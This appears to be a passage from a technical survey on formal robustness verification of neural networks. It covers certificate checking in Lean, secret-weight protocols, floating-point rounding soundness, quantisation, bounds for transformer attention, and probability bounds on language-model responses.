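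TorchLean can compute interval and CROWN bounds itself or take them from an outside program. An α,β-CROWN certificate, for instance, contains the limits for each neuron, the linear bounds, the slopes α and, if the search split any neurons, a list of which are active and which are inactive. The Lean checker recomputes each step and accepts the certificate only if its numbers match the checker's own.

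One experiment ran the checker on a linear classifier for 8 × 8 pixel images of digits. The classifier was right on 349 of 360 test images, and the checker certified 318 of them at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02. Each check took 0.032 milliseconds on average. However, a linear classifier has no ReLUs, so a single formula gives its worst margin without a search.

A harder test used 30 competition-style instances with fully connected MNIST networks:

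| Method | Proved | Time | Checked in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 of 30 | 6.1 s | yes |
| CROWN | 6 of 30 | 22.6 s | yes |
| CROWN with optimised slopes | 6 of 30 | 14.2 s | yes |
| α-CROWN outside Lean, on a GPU | 13 of 30 | 7.7 s | no |

The outside program proved more than twice as many claims, but its results count as TorchLean proofs only after the Lean checker replays them. Even the checked results in this table are weaker than full Lean theorems, because the replay used the computer's own floating-point numbers for speed, and Lean's kernel cannot check calculations with them.

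### What a successful check still takes on trust

A proof reduces what its reader has to trust, but the reader still has to trust, among other things, the checker and the compiler and computer it depends on. A verified checker moves part of this trust to the system that checked its correctness proof, such as Imandra or Lean's kernel. Many other people use and examine those systems, so errors in them are more likely to be found.

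The result also depends on whether the checker read the network correctly. Suppose a file converter loses the constant −0.75 from the small network's margin. On the box of radius 0.7, the smallest margin then appears to be 0.6, and a valid proof will show that it is positive. But the real network outputs B at (0.3, 0.3). TorchLean avoids this problem for networks defined in Lean. For the 30 MNIST instances, though, a Python program converted the standard competition files into a form that Lean could read, so those results also depend on that program.

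The specification needs human review as well. If it leaves out one of nine rival classes, the checker will accept a proof that doesn't cover that class. Even a complete claim about the network is only part of a safety argument for a whole system. Komendantskaya uses the example of a car whose braking is controlled by a neural network, and divides the full argument into three steps. The first is to prove that the network brakes hard enough, the second that this still holds after converting sensor readings to the network's inputs and its outputs to accelerations, and the third that such braking prevents a collision. A neural network verifier handles only the first.

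The last item is the arithmetic model. A proof checked in exact arithmetic is reliable for a network that also computes exactly, but real networks round their results. Isac and colleagues point out that verifiers currently assume an ideal mathematical version of the network. TorchLean includes a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, but it is slow. One stage of refining a neural controller took 1,212 seconds with this model, compared with about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch.

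### Proving robustness without revealing the weights

All of these checkers need the network's weights, which many companies keep secret. SecureCROWN, a two-party protocol by Song and colleagues, hides the weights from the owner of the input.

The protocol splits every private number into two random-looking shares. With numbers that wrap around at 16, for example, a weight of 5 could become the shares 11 and 10, because their sum, 21, wraps around to 5. Either share alone reveals nothing about the weight. To add two secret numbers, each party adds its own shares. To multiply them, the parties exchange messages and use up random numbers prepared in advance. SecureCROWN works the same way, but its numbers wrap around at 2⁶⁴.

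Ordinary bound propagation treats active, inactive and unstable neurons differently. Doing this on secret numbers would require a slow comparison protocol for every neuron. Song and colleagues instead use one formula for the slope in all three cases:

slope = ReLU(u) / (ReLU(u) + ReLU(−l) + 0.0001),

where l and u are the limits on the neuron's argument. This gives 0 for an inactive neuron, almost exactly 1 for an active one, and almost exactly u/(u − l) for an unstable one. The small constant prevents division by zero. It also makes the slopes slightly too low, so an upper line can dip just below the ReLU and the final bound can come out slightly too high. Song and colleagues analyse the size of this error, and in their tests the protocol always reached the same verdict as an ordinary verifier. Where a bound is only just above zero, though, a careful user would subtract the possible error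 first.

The costs grow quickly with the size of the network:

| Network | Data exchanged | Random data prepared in advance | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 neurons | 0.8 MB | 39 MB | 0.2 s |
| MNIST, 7 layers of 256 neurons | 239 MB | 11.9 GB | 29 s |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 200 neurons | 604 MB | 31 GB | 71 s |

After this preparation, the joint computation for the largest network took between 151 and 200 seconds, depending on the connection. Each run covers only one of the nine rival classes, and the random data cannot be reused. The protocol works only for fully connected ReLU networks, and both parties know the number and size of the layers.

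The owner of the input can trust the result only if both parties follow the protocol and the third party that prepares the random data does not cooperate with either of them. The model's owner could also enter the weights of a different, more robust network. To prevent this, the model's owner would have to publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, and show that both the protocol and the deployed service use those weights.

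The protocol also doesn't produce a witness that anyone else can check later. A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs, could in principle provide one. Song and colleagues note that such proofs already exist for a network's ordinary outputs. Checking a Farkas proof takes only additions, multiplications and comparisons, so the same technique could cover this check, but the prover would have to process every leaf of a tree that may have tens of thousands.

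## Carrying a certificate over to the deployed network

Most certificates are for a network that computes with exact real numbers. The deployed network rounds the result of almost every operation, so a certificate can be false for it. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and CORA among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic.

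### How rounding changes a sum

Networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which stores a number as a fixed count of binary digits multiplied by a power of two. Half precision keeps 11 digits, single precision 24 and double precision 53. The machine rounds the result of each operation to the nearest number that fits.

Single precision can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 exactly, but the next one it can represent is 16,777,218. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between these two, and the standard rounding rule takes it down to 2²⁴. As a result, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The order of operations also matters, because (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 equals 1 in both.

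The same thing can happen in the small network with the margin h₁ − h₂ − 0.75. At the input (2²⁴, 0.5), its exact margin is 0.25 and the decision is A. In single precision, h₁ and h₂ both round to 2²⁴. The logit of A then rounds to 2²⁴ − 1, while the logit of B is 2²⁴, so the network outputs B. In exact arithmetic, A wins everywhere within 0.1 of this input, so a correct certificate exists for A even though the deployed network outputs B. Such a large input is unrealistic, but rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in a calculation, even when the margin is small.

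A real layer adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and the order of the additions depends on the system. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the ONNX format does not specify this order. Parallel hardware splits a sum into parts, a library may switch between several algorithms for the same convolution, and a runtime may merge neighbouring layers to save time. The batch size (the number of inputs processed together) can also change the order. The same network file can therefore give slightly different outputs on two machines, or in two runs on one machine.

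### Counterexamples that depend on the hardware

A single forward pass on a counterexample is enough to refute a claim, but the result can depend on the machine. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a claim on one machine and not on another, which they had not seen in earlier years. They therefore scored the results twice, first requiring a real violation in their own environment and then allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The table shows the number of wrong answers under each rule.

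| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The number of correct refutations stayed the same for every tool. The extra wrong answers were all "holds" verdicts that a counterexample overturned only because of the tolerance. Most came from SobolBox, whose developer describes its "holds" verdicts as unsound because they rest on sampling. For the other tools, the higher counts do not show that they made errors. If the lowest margin in a region is 5 × 10⁻⁷, the claim is true, but it can still be refuted under a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

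Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample counts against a rival tool only if it breaks the claim without any tolerance. A tool whose counterexample needed a tolerance of up to 10⁻⁴ on the output still received full points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program they use for this check also rounds. Using the same version each time makes borderline results reproducible, but it can't make them valid for every implementation. Anyone who wants to refute a claim about a deployed system should therefore run the counterexample on that system.

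### Rounding in the verifier

A verifier's own calculations also have rounding errors. If the exact lower bound on a margin is slightly negative but the verifier computes a slightly positive number, it reports "proved" without justification, even for the ideal network. Verifiers usually prevent this with directed rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up so that the computed interval always contains the exact one.

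Tsao and Talbot report in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that few neural network verifiers use directed rounding to keep their bounds sound. PyRAT does so on a CPU, but its GPU version lacks this guarantee because it relies on PyTorch, which doesn't let a program choose the rounding direction. Handing part of the problem to a mixed-integer solver can also undermine soundness. In preliminary tests on SAT ReLU, a benchmark with known answers, Tsao and Talbot found unsound results from several leading verifiers. They propose a solver called JET that uses directed rounding on a GPU.

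Even a verifier with perfect arithmetic does not account for rounding in the network. The formally verified certifier by Tobler, Syeda and Murray, which computes with exact fractions, has this limitation.

### Bounds that miss the deployed output

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the exact output, and practically sound if it bounds every output the deployed network can produce, given its number format, hardware and order of operations. If the order varies from run to run, one input can have several outputs, and the bounds must contain all of them.

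They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, even for a plain sum of constants. The numbers 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ are enough to show why. This table compares single-precision intervals, computed with directed rounding, with the output of an ordinary single-precision sum:

| Order of operations | Verifier's interval | Deployed output |
|---|---|---|
| (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ | from 0 to 2 | 0 |
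| (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 | from 1 to 1 | 1 |

Both intervals contain the exact sum, 1, so both are theoretically sound. Each also contains the output of a network that adds in the same order. But if the verifier subtracts first and the network adds first, the verifier's interval contains only 1 while the network outputs 0. Directed rounding doesn't help, because subtracting first involves no rounding.

Interval bounds therefore carry over to a deployed network when the verifier follows the network's order of operations, precision and rounding rules. If the order is unknown or varies, this isn't guaranteed. Szász and colleagues show that CROWN, DeepPoly and zonotope methods have the same problem, because on a sum of constants they do essentially the same calculation as interval arithmetic. A verifier could look for the order that gives the lowest output, but simple rules such as adding the largest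 numbers first don't always find it. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding this order is NP-hard in general.

An attacker can build networks that exploit this gap, and none of the verifiers Szász and colleagues tested detected all of them. The gap therefore matters most when the user has no reason to trust whoever supplied the network.

Another approach is to use an error bound that holds for every order. In a sum of n numbers, each number passes through at most n − 1 additions, and each addition introduces a relative error of at most u, which is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. Whatever the order, the total error is at most

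((1 + u)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) × (the sum of the numbers' absolute values).

For the three numbers above, the formula gives an error of about 4, so the output must lie between about −3 and 5. This range is wide for a sum that equals 1, but it includes the results of both orders of addition. For a network with values of ordinary size, the same formula gives a very small error.

### A certificate that allows for rounding

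Murray applies this kind of bound to Lipschitz certificates. These guarantee a decision when the margin exceeds Lε, where L is the margin's Lipschitz constant. Since L is usually larger than the rate at which the margin actually falls, the certificates might seem to have enough slack to cover rounding errors.

Murray tested this by searching for false certificates from the formally verified certifier on three image classifiers running in single precision. Starting from test images, Murray moved to the decision boundary and looked for two nearby inputs that the network classified differently even though the certifier had certified one of them at that distance. Murray found 30 such pairs for each network, so the slack does not make the certificates sound. But the radii were only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. In half precision they were about 0.0004 to 0.009, and in double precision they were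 below 10⁻¹⁴.

At the usual ℓ2 radii for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, an attack limited to images with ordinary pixel values found no counterexample to the certificate of any test image. It may have missed some, but the rounding errors in these networks are tiny and most certificates have slack. But the original certifier doesn't check that the errors are tiny, so it would issue the same certificates even if they weren't.

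Increasing L can't fix this, because a network that rounds has no Lipschitz constant. Two inputs can be arbitrarily close together and still produce outputs that differ by a fixed rounding step. Murray keeps the constant of the exact network and subtracts two allowances for rounding. The new check, which must hold for every rival class, is

(computed margin at x) − Lε − E₀ − E₁ > 0.

E₀ is an upper limit on how far rounding can move the margin at x itself, and E₁ is the same limit for every point within ε of x. The proof has three steps:

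1. The exact margin at x is at least the computed margin minus E₀.
2. At any point x′ within ε of x, the exact margin is lower than at x by at most Lε.
3. The computed margin at x′ is at least the exact margin there minus E₁.

If the check succeeds, the computed margin is therefore positive throughout the region.

The certifier calculates both allowances layer by layer. Each layer can multiply the error it receives by at most slightly more than its Lipschitz constant, and it adds new rounding errors proportional to the size of the numbers it handles. The certifier also checks that no number can exceed the largest value the format can hold, because the error bounds would not apply if one did.

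At (1, 1), the small network has a margin of 1.25 and L is 2, so at an ℓ2 radius of 0.62 the ordinary check leaves 1.25 − 2 × 0.62 = 0.01. Murray's formulas give a combined allowance of about 0.000003 in single precision, so the certificate still holds. In half precision the allowance is about 0.025, which is more than 0.01, so the check fails. The check can certify a radius of at most about 0.612 in half precision, compared with the exact safe radius of 0.625.

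The method needs an upper bound on each layer's Lipschitz constant. Murray uses Gram iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its own transpose and approaches the constant from above. For a layer that doubles one coordinate and leaves the other unchanged, successive estimates are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001, and the true constant is 2. With exact fractions, this took tens of hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Murray instead uses double precision and adds a bound on the rounding errors at each step, which takes under 20 seconds and gives almost identical Lipschitz bounds.

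### What the allowance costs

Murray measured certified accuracy on six networks, all running in single precision. HIGGS is a dataset of particle-physics measurements, and the two EMNIST sets contain handwritten characters in 62 and 47 classes. The last column shows the results when measurements of the network replace some of the worst-case estimates.

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Assuming exact arithmetic | With allowance for rounding | With allowance and measurements |
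|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy falls by more than half. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while the term Lε grows with the radius. CIFAR-10 loses more because its inputs are on average about 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times on 62-class EMNIST. The average rounding allowance is therefore slightly larger than the average Lε on CIFAR-10, but only 8% of it on EMNIST. Network size does not explain the difference, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses less than one percentage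 point.

Losing a certificate does not show that rounding changes the decision, because the allowance assumes that the worst errors occur in every layer and reinforce one another, which rarely happens. To get a tighter estimate, Murray runs the network in double precision on the same input, x. The difference between the two runs, plus a very small allowance for error in the double-precision run, bounds the single-precision error at x. The other points in the region are too many to measure, so Murray computes a smaller allowance for them from the sizes of the layers' values at x, increased by the most they can change within the radius. On CIFAR-10 this recovers 10.6 of the 19 percentage points lost. The bound is still sound, but the extra run makes the method better suited to checks before deployment.

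In double precision, allowing for rounding doesn't reduce the number of certificates. In half precision, the method produces no certificates for any of the networks. The certifier doesn't attempt CIFAR-10 in half precision, because the first layer adds up 3,072 products and the possible relative error exceeds 100%. Many accelerators multiply numbers in half precision but add them up in single precision, which causes smaller errors. Murray identifies this as a way to bring certification to low-precision formats, but the current theory doesn't cover it.

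The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The guarantee also depends on the runtime following the standard rounding rules. In Murray's tests, TensorFlow replaced extremely small single-precision numbers with zero, which those rules don't allow, so Murray ran the networks with a different program. An extension of the theory covers this behaviour with almost no drawback, but Rocq has not checked its proof.

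### Comparison with ERAN

ERAN is an older verifier that also accounts for rounding in the network. According to Murray, it is the only other publicly available tool that has done so on networks of this size. It works with ℓ∞ boxes, so Murray gave it the largest box that fits inside each ℓ2 ball. Proving robustness over that box is easier than proving it over the whole ball.

ERAN's GPU version has a single-precision setting, but with it ERAN certified at most 0.02% of test images on four of the five image networks. Murray therefore modified ERAN to calculate in double precision and account for only part of the network's single-precision rounding. This version is not fully sound for single precision, and the simplification favours ERAN. Each cell shows certified accuracy for exact arithmetic, then for single precision.

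| Dataset | Murray, with measurements | Modified ERAN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% → 95.31% | 97.09% → 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% → 79.08% | 49.43% → 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% → 27.52% | 41.26% → 3.00% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% → 75.01% | 74.46% → 52.13% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% → 70.06% | 54.54% → 0.69% |

ERAN certifies more CIFAR-10 images than Murray's method when it assumes exact arithmetic, but it loses nearly all of them once it allows for rounding. ERAN widens its bounds at every multiplication in its analysis, and the widening compounds as it substitutes back through the layers. Murray's method subtracts a single rounding allowance from the final margin. It also took only 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while the modified ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU. But all five networks had been trained for Lipschitz certification,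 so the difference in accuracy might narrow or reverse on networks trained in other ways.

One can also translate the network into a C program and give it to a general software verifier that models floating-point numbers. In principle this covers the actual implementation. But Cordeiro and colleagues report that software verifiers struggle with the size and complexity of neural network code. The largest network in one benchmark of this kind has 170,000 parameters, and the verifiers solved few of its instances.

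### Quantised networks

Quantisation stores a network's numbers in a smaller format, usually 8-bit integers, to save memory and time. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no sum exceeds the format's range, which avoids one of the main problems with floating-point arithmetic. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, as a route to practically sound verification because its rounding errors have a known limit.

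A quantised network computes a different function from the original, so the old certificate no longer applies. Rounding the small network's constants to whole numbers changes −0.75 to −1, which reduces the safe ℓ∞ radius around (1, 1) from 0.625 to 0.5. A certificate for radius 0.55 was correct for the original network, but the quantised one outputs B at (0.45, 0.45).

The most direct solution is to verify the quantised network itself. Cordeiro and colleagues note that this requires different methods from those α,β-CROWN and Marabou use, such as integer programming or SMT solvers that model individual bits. For some networks whose weights each take one of two values, verification reduces to Boolean satisfiability.

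One can also bound the difference between the two networks over the region. In the example, quantisation lowers the margin by exactly 0.25 everywhere, so any certificate that proved a margin above 0.25 carries over. Murray notes that existing methods for bounding such differences assume exact arithmetic in both networks, so rounding error must still be accounted for separately.

### Certifying the system that runs

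These results suggest a procedure for anyone who wants a certificate to apply to a deployed network:

1. **Fix the weights.** Export the exact values that the deployed network will use, in their final format, and give the same values to the verifier. Converting them afterwards creates a different network.
2. **Fix the preprocessing.** Record how the system resizes, crops and rescales its inputs, and either include these steps in the verified network or translate the region through them. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 6% difference in accuracy between image-recognition pipelines once camera noise and image processing are included.
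3. **Fix the arithmetic.** Record the number format, rounding rules, hardware, library versions and batch size. Use settings that keep the order of operations the same in every run, if the software has them. Otherwise, use an error bound that covers every order.
4. **Allow for rounding twice.** Use exact arithmetic or directed rounding in the verifier, and subtract a separate bound on the rounding errors in the network. Certify only if the remaining margin is positive.
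5. **Test the result on the deployed system.** Run the certified examples and any reported counterexamples there, and investigate differences that exceed the error bound.
6. **Repeat after every change.** Quantisation, retraining, a new GPU or a library update can each invalidate one of the earlier steps.

The third step is often the hardest, because a fast runtime may choose its algorithms automatically. *TAO* (2025) mentions FPRev, a tool that can work out the order in which a system adds numbers, and software that makes results exactly reproducible but is considerably slower and takes considerable engineering work. *TAO* accepts small differences and checks whether each operation's result lies within an allowed range. These ranges come partly from theoretical error bounds and partly from errors measured in practice. The measured limits can help detect a faulty or dishonest computation,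 but a certificate needs the theoretical bounds, because errors may exceed those measured.

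## Transformers and language models

Most certificates so far are for networks that classify images or take a few sensor values as input. No comparable certificates exist for language models, which far more people use. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), SMT solvers and abstract interpretation (which includes bound propagation) still work only for small networks.

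A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all language models are transformers, and so are many recent image classifiers, which treat small patches of an image as tokens. Transformers are difficult to bound because of an operation called attention.

### Attention multiplies uncertain numbers

A transformer layer holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token. From each vector it computes three more, the query, the key and the value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, which determines how much the first token draws on the second. The softmax function turns a row of K scores s₁, …, s_K into positive weights that add up to 1:

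aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)).

The layer then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) writes the whole operation as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and √d is a fixed scaling factor.

A layer of the small network multiplies each uncertain number by a fixed weight, so linear bounds pass through the multiplication without loss. Attention multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, first queries by keys and then attention weights by values. Suppose a query is x and a key is 2 − x, with x between 0.5 and 1.5. Their product is 1 − (x − 1)², which lies between 0.75 and 1. Interval arithmetic uses only the range of each factor, 0.5 to 1.5, so it gives the product a range from 0.25 to 2.25, eight times as wide as the true one.

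Linear bounds do better. If a query q and a key k are both at least 0.5, then (q − 0.5)(k − 0.5) is never negative, and multiplying out gives

qk ≥ 0.5q + 0.5k − 0.25.

Here q + k = 2, so the lower bound is 0.75, which is exact. The upper bound is looser. Because (1.5 − q)(k − 0.5) is also never negative, qk is at most 0.5q + 1.5k − 0.75 = 2.25 − x. This bound is 1.75 at x = 0.5, where the true product is 0.75. A single score in a real model sums many such products, one for each coordinate of the query and key.

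### An exact bound for one softmax row

When a verifier works backwards from the margin to a softmax row, it has a fixed coefficient cⱼ for each weight aⱼ and a range for each score. It then needs the lowest possible value of c₁a₁ + … + c_Ka_K. Earlier methods lose precision because they enclose the softmax in a simpler shape before applying the coefficients. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes the minimum exactly.

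Writing yⱼ for exp(sⱼ) turns the expression into an average of the coefficients, in which yⱼ is the weight of cⱼ:

(c₁y₁ + … + c_Ky_K) / (y₁ + … + y_K).

If all the y's except one stay fixed, the expression has the form (cy + A)/(y + D). Its slope has the same sign as cD − A, which does not depend on y, so its lowest value is at one end of y's range. This holds for every score, so some combination of highest and lowest scores gives the minimum, but there are 2ᴷ such combinations.

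Sorting the coefficients leaves only K + 1 cases to check. Raising a score yⱼ pulls the average towards its coefficient cⱼ. At the minimum, every score whose coefficient is below the average must therefore take its highest value, and every score whose coefficient is above the average must take its lowest. (Scores whose coefficients equal the average make no difference.) The verifier tries each possible dividing point in the sorted list and keeps the smallest result.

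For example, take three tokens with coefficients −5, 0 and 11, and let each y lie between 1 and 2. The four candidates are:

- all at their lowest: (−5 + 0 + 11)/3 = 2
- the first at its highest: (−10 + 0 + 11)/4 = 0.25
- the first two at their highest: (−10 + 0 + 11)/5 = 0.2
- all at their highest: (−10 + 0 + 22)/6 = 2

The exact minimum is 0.2. A verifier that bounded each softmax weight separately would place each between 0.2 and 0.5 and get a lower bound of −5 × 0.5 + 11 × 0.2 = −0.3. These two weights can't occur together, because the first weight reaches 0.5 only when the second y is 1, and the third weight drops to 0.2 only when the second y is 2.

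Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi added this step to a CROWN-style verifier and tested it on small attention models that classify MNIST digits. The table shows the share of correctly classified images that each version certified.

| Task | ℓ∞ radius | CROWN | With Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| Two classes, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Two classes, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
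| Two classes, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| Ten classes, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten classes, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The improvement is large for telling 0 from 1, but with all ten digits almost nothing can be certified at radius 0.03, which is less than a third of the usual MNIST radius of 0.1. Adding the other parts of a transformer layer makes certification even harder. On Fashion MNIST, a complete one-layer model classified 70.8% of images correctly, but its certified accuracy at radius 0.02 was 5.6% with CROWN and 14.0% when the verifier kept the better of the two bounds.

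On some small attention blocks, the new step certified more inputs than branch and bound with α,β-CROWN, for example 62.5% against 50.0%. It took less than a tenth of a second per input, while branch and bound took several minutes. On a block with a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, α-CROWN's optimised slopes did better.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no sound method that uses only the coefficients and the score ranges can improve on this bound. The remaining looseness comes partly from treating the scores as independent. If the three scores in the example always rose and fell together, every weight would stay at one third and the true minimum would be 2, not 0.2.

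### How far verification of transformers has got

These experiments used models with a single attention layer. In deeper models, the looseness multiplies from layer to layer, as it does in ReLU networks.

The vision transformers in the verification competition are small for this reason. Ladner and colleagues describe two models, with two and three layers, that each have about 70,000 parameters, a millionth as many as a language model with 70 billion. The designers also replaced layer normalisation, which rescales each vector by an amount that depends on the vector itself, with batch normalisation, which applies a fixed rescaling once training is over. The models classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The tested radius is 1/255, a single brightness step, and even the winning verifier settled only 123 of the 200 instances within the time limit of 100 seconds per instance.

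Two other competition benchmarks include vision transformers. In one, networks with up to 68 million parameters generate a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, then estimate the distance from the picture. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 instances. But only five inputs vary (the requested distance and four random numbers), so this success does not carry over to images in which every pixel can change. For language models, Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT, a September 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen that works towards verifying large GPT models.

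Designers could instead limit how fast a transformer's output can change, as in Lipschitz networks. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, argue against this for language models. They think step-by-step procedures require attention to switch sharply from one token to another, which a tight limit prevents. Combining the limits across layers also overestimates how much the output can change, and the limits apply to distances between vectors rather than between texts. LipNeXt shows that a Lipschitz network can have two billion parameters, but it classifies images and doesn't use attention.

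So far, the obstacles are computational. With unlimited computing power, a verifier could keep splitting a region until the bounds were tight enough, for a model of any depth. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* predicts that progress in abstract interpretation will make some individual properties verifiable for models with billions of parameters.

### Choosing a region for text

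Deciding which input changes a certificate should cover is another problem, and more computing power would not solve it. A small change to every pixel usually leaves a picture of a dog recognisable. Text has no equivalent, because tokens come from a fixed list and changing one token, such as "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

Researchers can define a region by listing acceptable substitutes for each word. If each of 20 words has five options, including the original, the region contains about 95 trillion sentences. The model represents each word as a vector, called its embedding. At each position, the verifier can draw a box around the embeddings of all the options, then compute bounds on the model's output over these boxes instead of checking each sentence. Two groups, led by Robin Jia and Po-Sen Huang, published certificates against word substitutions in 2019.

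The certificate depends on the list of allowed word substitutions. "Spicy" can replace "hot" in a sentence about curry but not in one about the weather. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* notes that nobody has yet developed an adequate mathematical model of tokens and changes of meaning, so people have to judge which sentences belong in the region the certificate covers.

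The safeNLP benchmark uses boxes around whole sentences. It has two tasks. One is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other concerns medical questions to chatbots. Its designers built each region in four steps:

1. They took a sentence from the class that the network should recognise.
2. They produced variants meant to keep its meaning, by changing characters and words and by asking a language model, Vicuna, for paraphrases.
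3. They converted the variants into vectors with another language model, Sentence-BERT, and represented each sentence by 30 numbers.
4. They took the smallest box containing all of these vectors.

The claim is that a classifier with 128 hidden neurons gives the expected answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN settled every instance, but it analysed this small classifier, not Sentence-BERT, which does most of the interpretation of the sentence.

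Almost no point in such a box corresponds to a sentence. For example, if two synonyms have embeddings (1, 3) and (2, 4), the box around them also has corners at (1, 4) and (2, 3), which may not represent any word. As with the boxes around camera motion, a proof for the whole box still holds for the real inputs, but a counterexample may not be a real input.

The box can also miss a new paraphrase whose embedding lies outside it, or include the embedding of a sentence with a different meaning, for which the guaranteed answer would be wrong. A system can at least detect the first problem by computing a new sentence's embedding and checking whether it lies in a certified box. If the embedding is inside one, the classifier's answer is already proved.

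A claim about every text up to a certain length would avoid the question of meaning. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the number of such texts grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ texts of ten tokens. A verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all, because any text it skips could violate the claim. This limit does not apply to verifiers that analyse the weights, and unlimited computing power would in principle overcome it.

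The property still needs a formal definition. "The response is not harmful" isn't a formal statement, and whether a program is secure is undecidable in general, so someone has to choose a computable test, such as a list of forbidden words or another neural network. The guarantee covers only what that test detects.

### Sampled responses and secret weights

Unlike a classifier, which produces one decision, a language model generates a response one token at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones. A certificate that the most likely next token stays the same therefore covers only one step of the response.

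Most systems choose tokens at random according to their probabilities. Since softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, the claim "the model never produces this response" is false for any response within the length limit, unless the system discards unlikely tokens. A claim about the probability of an undesirable response is more useful. If responses have a maximum length, this probability can in principle be calculated exactly, although the calculation is enormous.

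Outsiders often cannot run bound propagation on a company's model, because they need its weights and many companies do not release them. Protocols that keep the weights secret during verification have so far handled only small, fully connected networks.

### Bounding the probability of passing a test

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, bound the probability that a model's response to one fixed prompt passes a given test. The test can be any deterministic program that reads the complete response. Their method explores the possible responses as a tree:

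1. Start with the empty response, which has probability 1.
2. Pick the most probable response that is still undecided.
3. If it is incomplete, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and add the extended responses to the tree.
4. If it is complete, run the test and record whether it passes.
5. Repeat until every undecided response has a probability below a chosen tolerance, or until the budget runs out.

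Suppose the search has found passing responses with a total probability of 0.6 and failing ones with 0.25. The remaining 0.15 is undecided, so the probability of passing lies between 0.6 and 0.75. The interval is valid whenever the search stops. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that expanding the most probable incomplete response first reaches any tolerance with the fewest runs of the model. Extending a response cannot raise its probability, so this order expands only the incomplete responses above the tolerance, and any other method has to expand those too.

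Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task, all with system prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. In the toxicity task, a response fails if the classifier Detoxify gives it a toxicity score of at least 0.5. In the code task, it fails if it matches a rule for insecure C or C++ code. They call a prompt "safe" if the response passes with a probability of at least 90%, "risky" if that probability is lower, and "open" if the interval doesn't show which.

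| Model | Chance of a non-toxic response, average bounds | Toxicity: risky / safe / open | Code: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68–91% | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57–79% | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3–32% | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–39% | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2–24% | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

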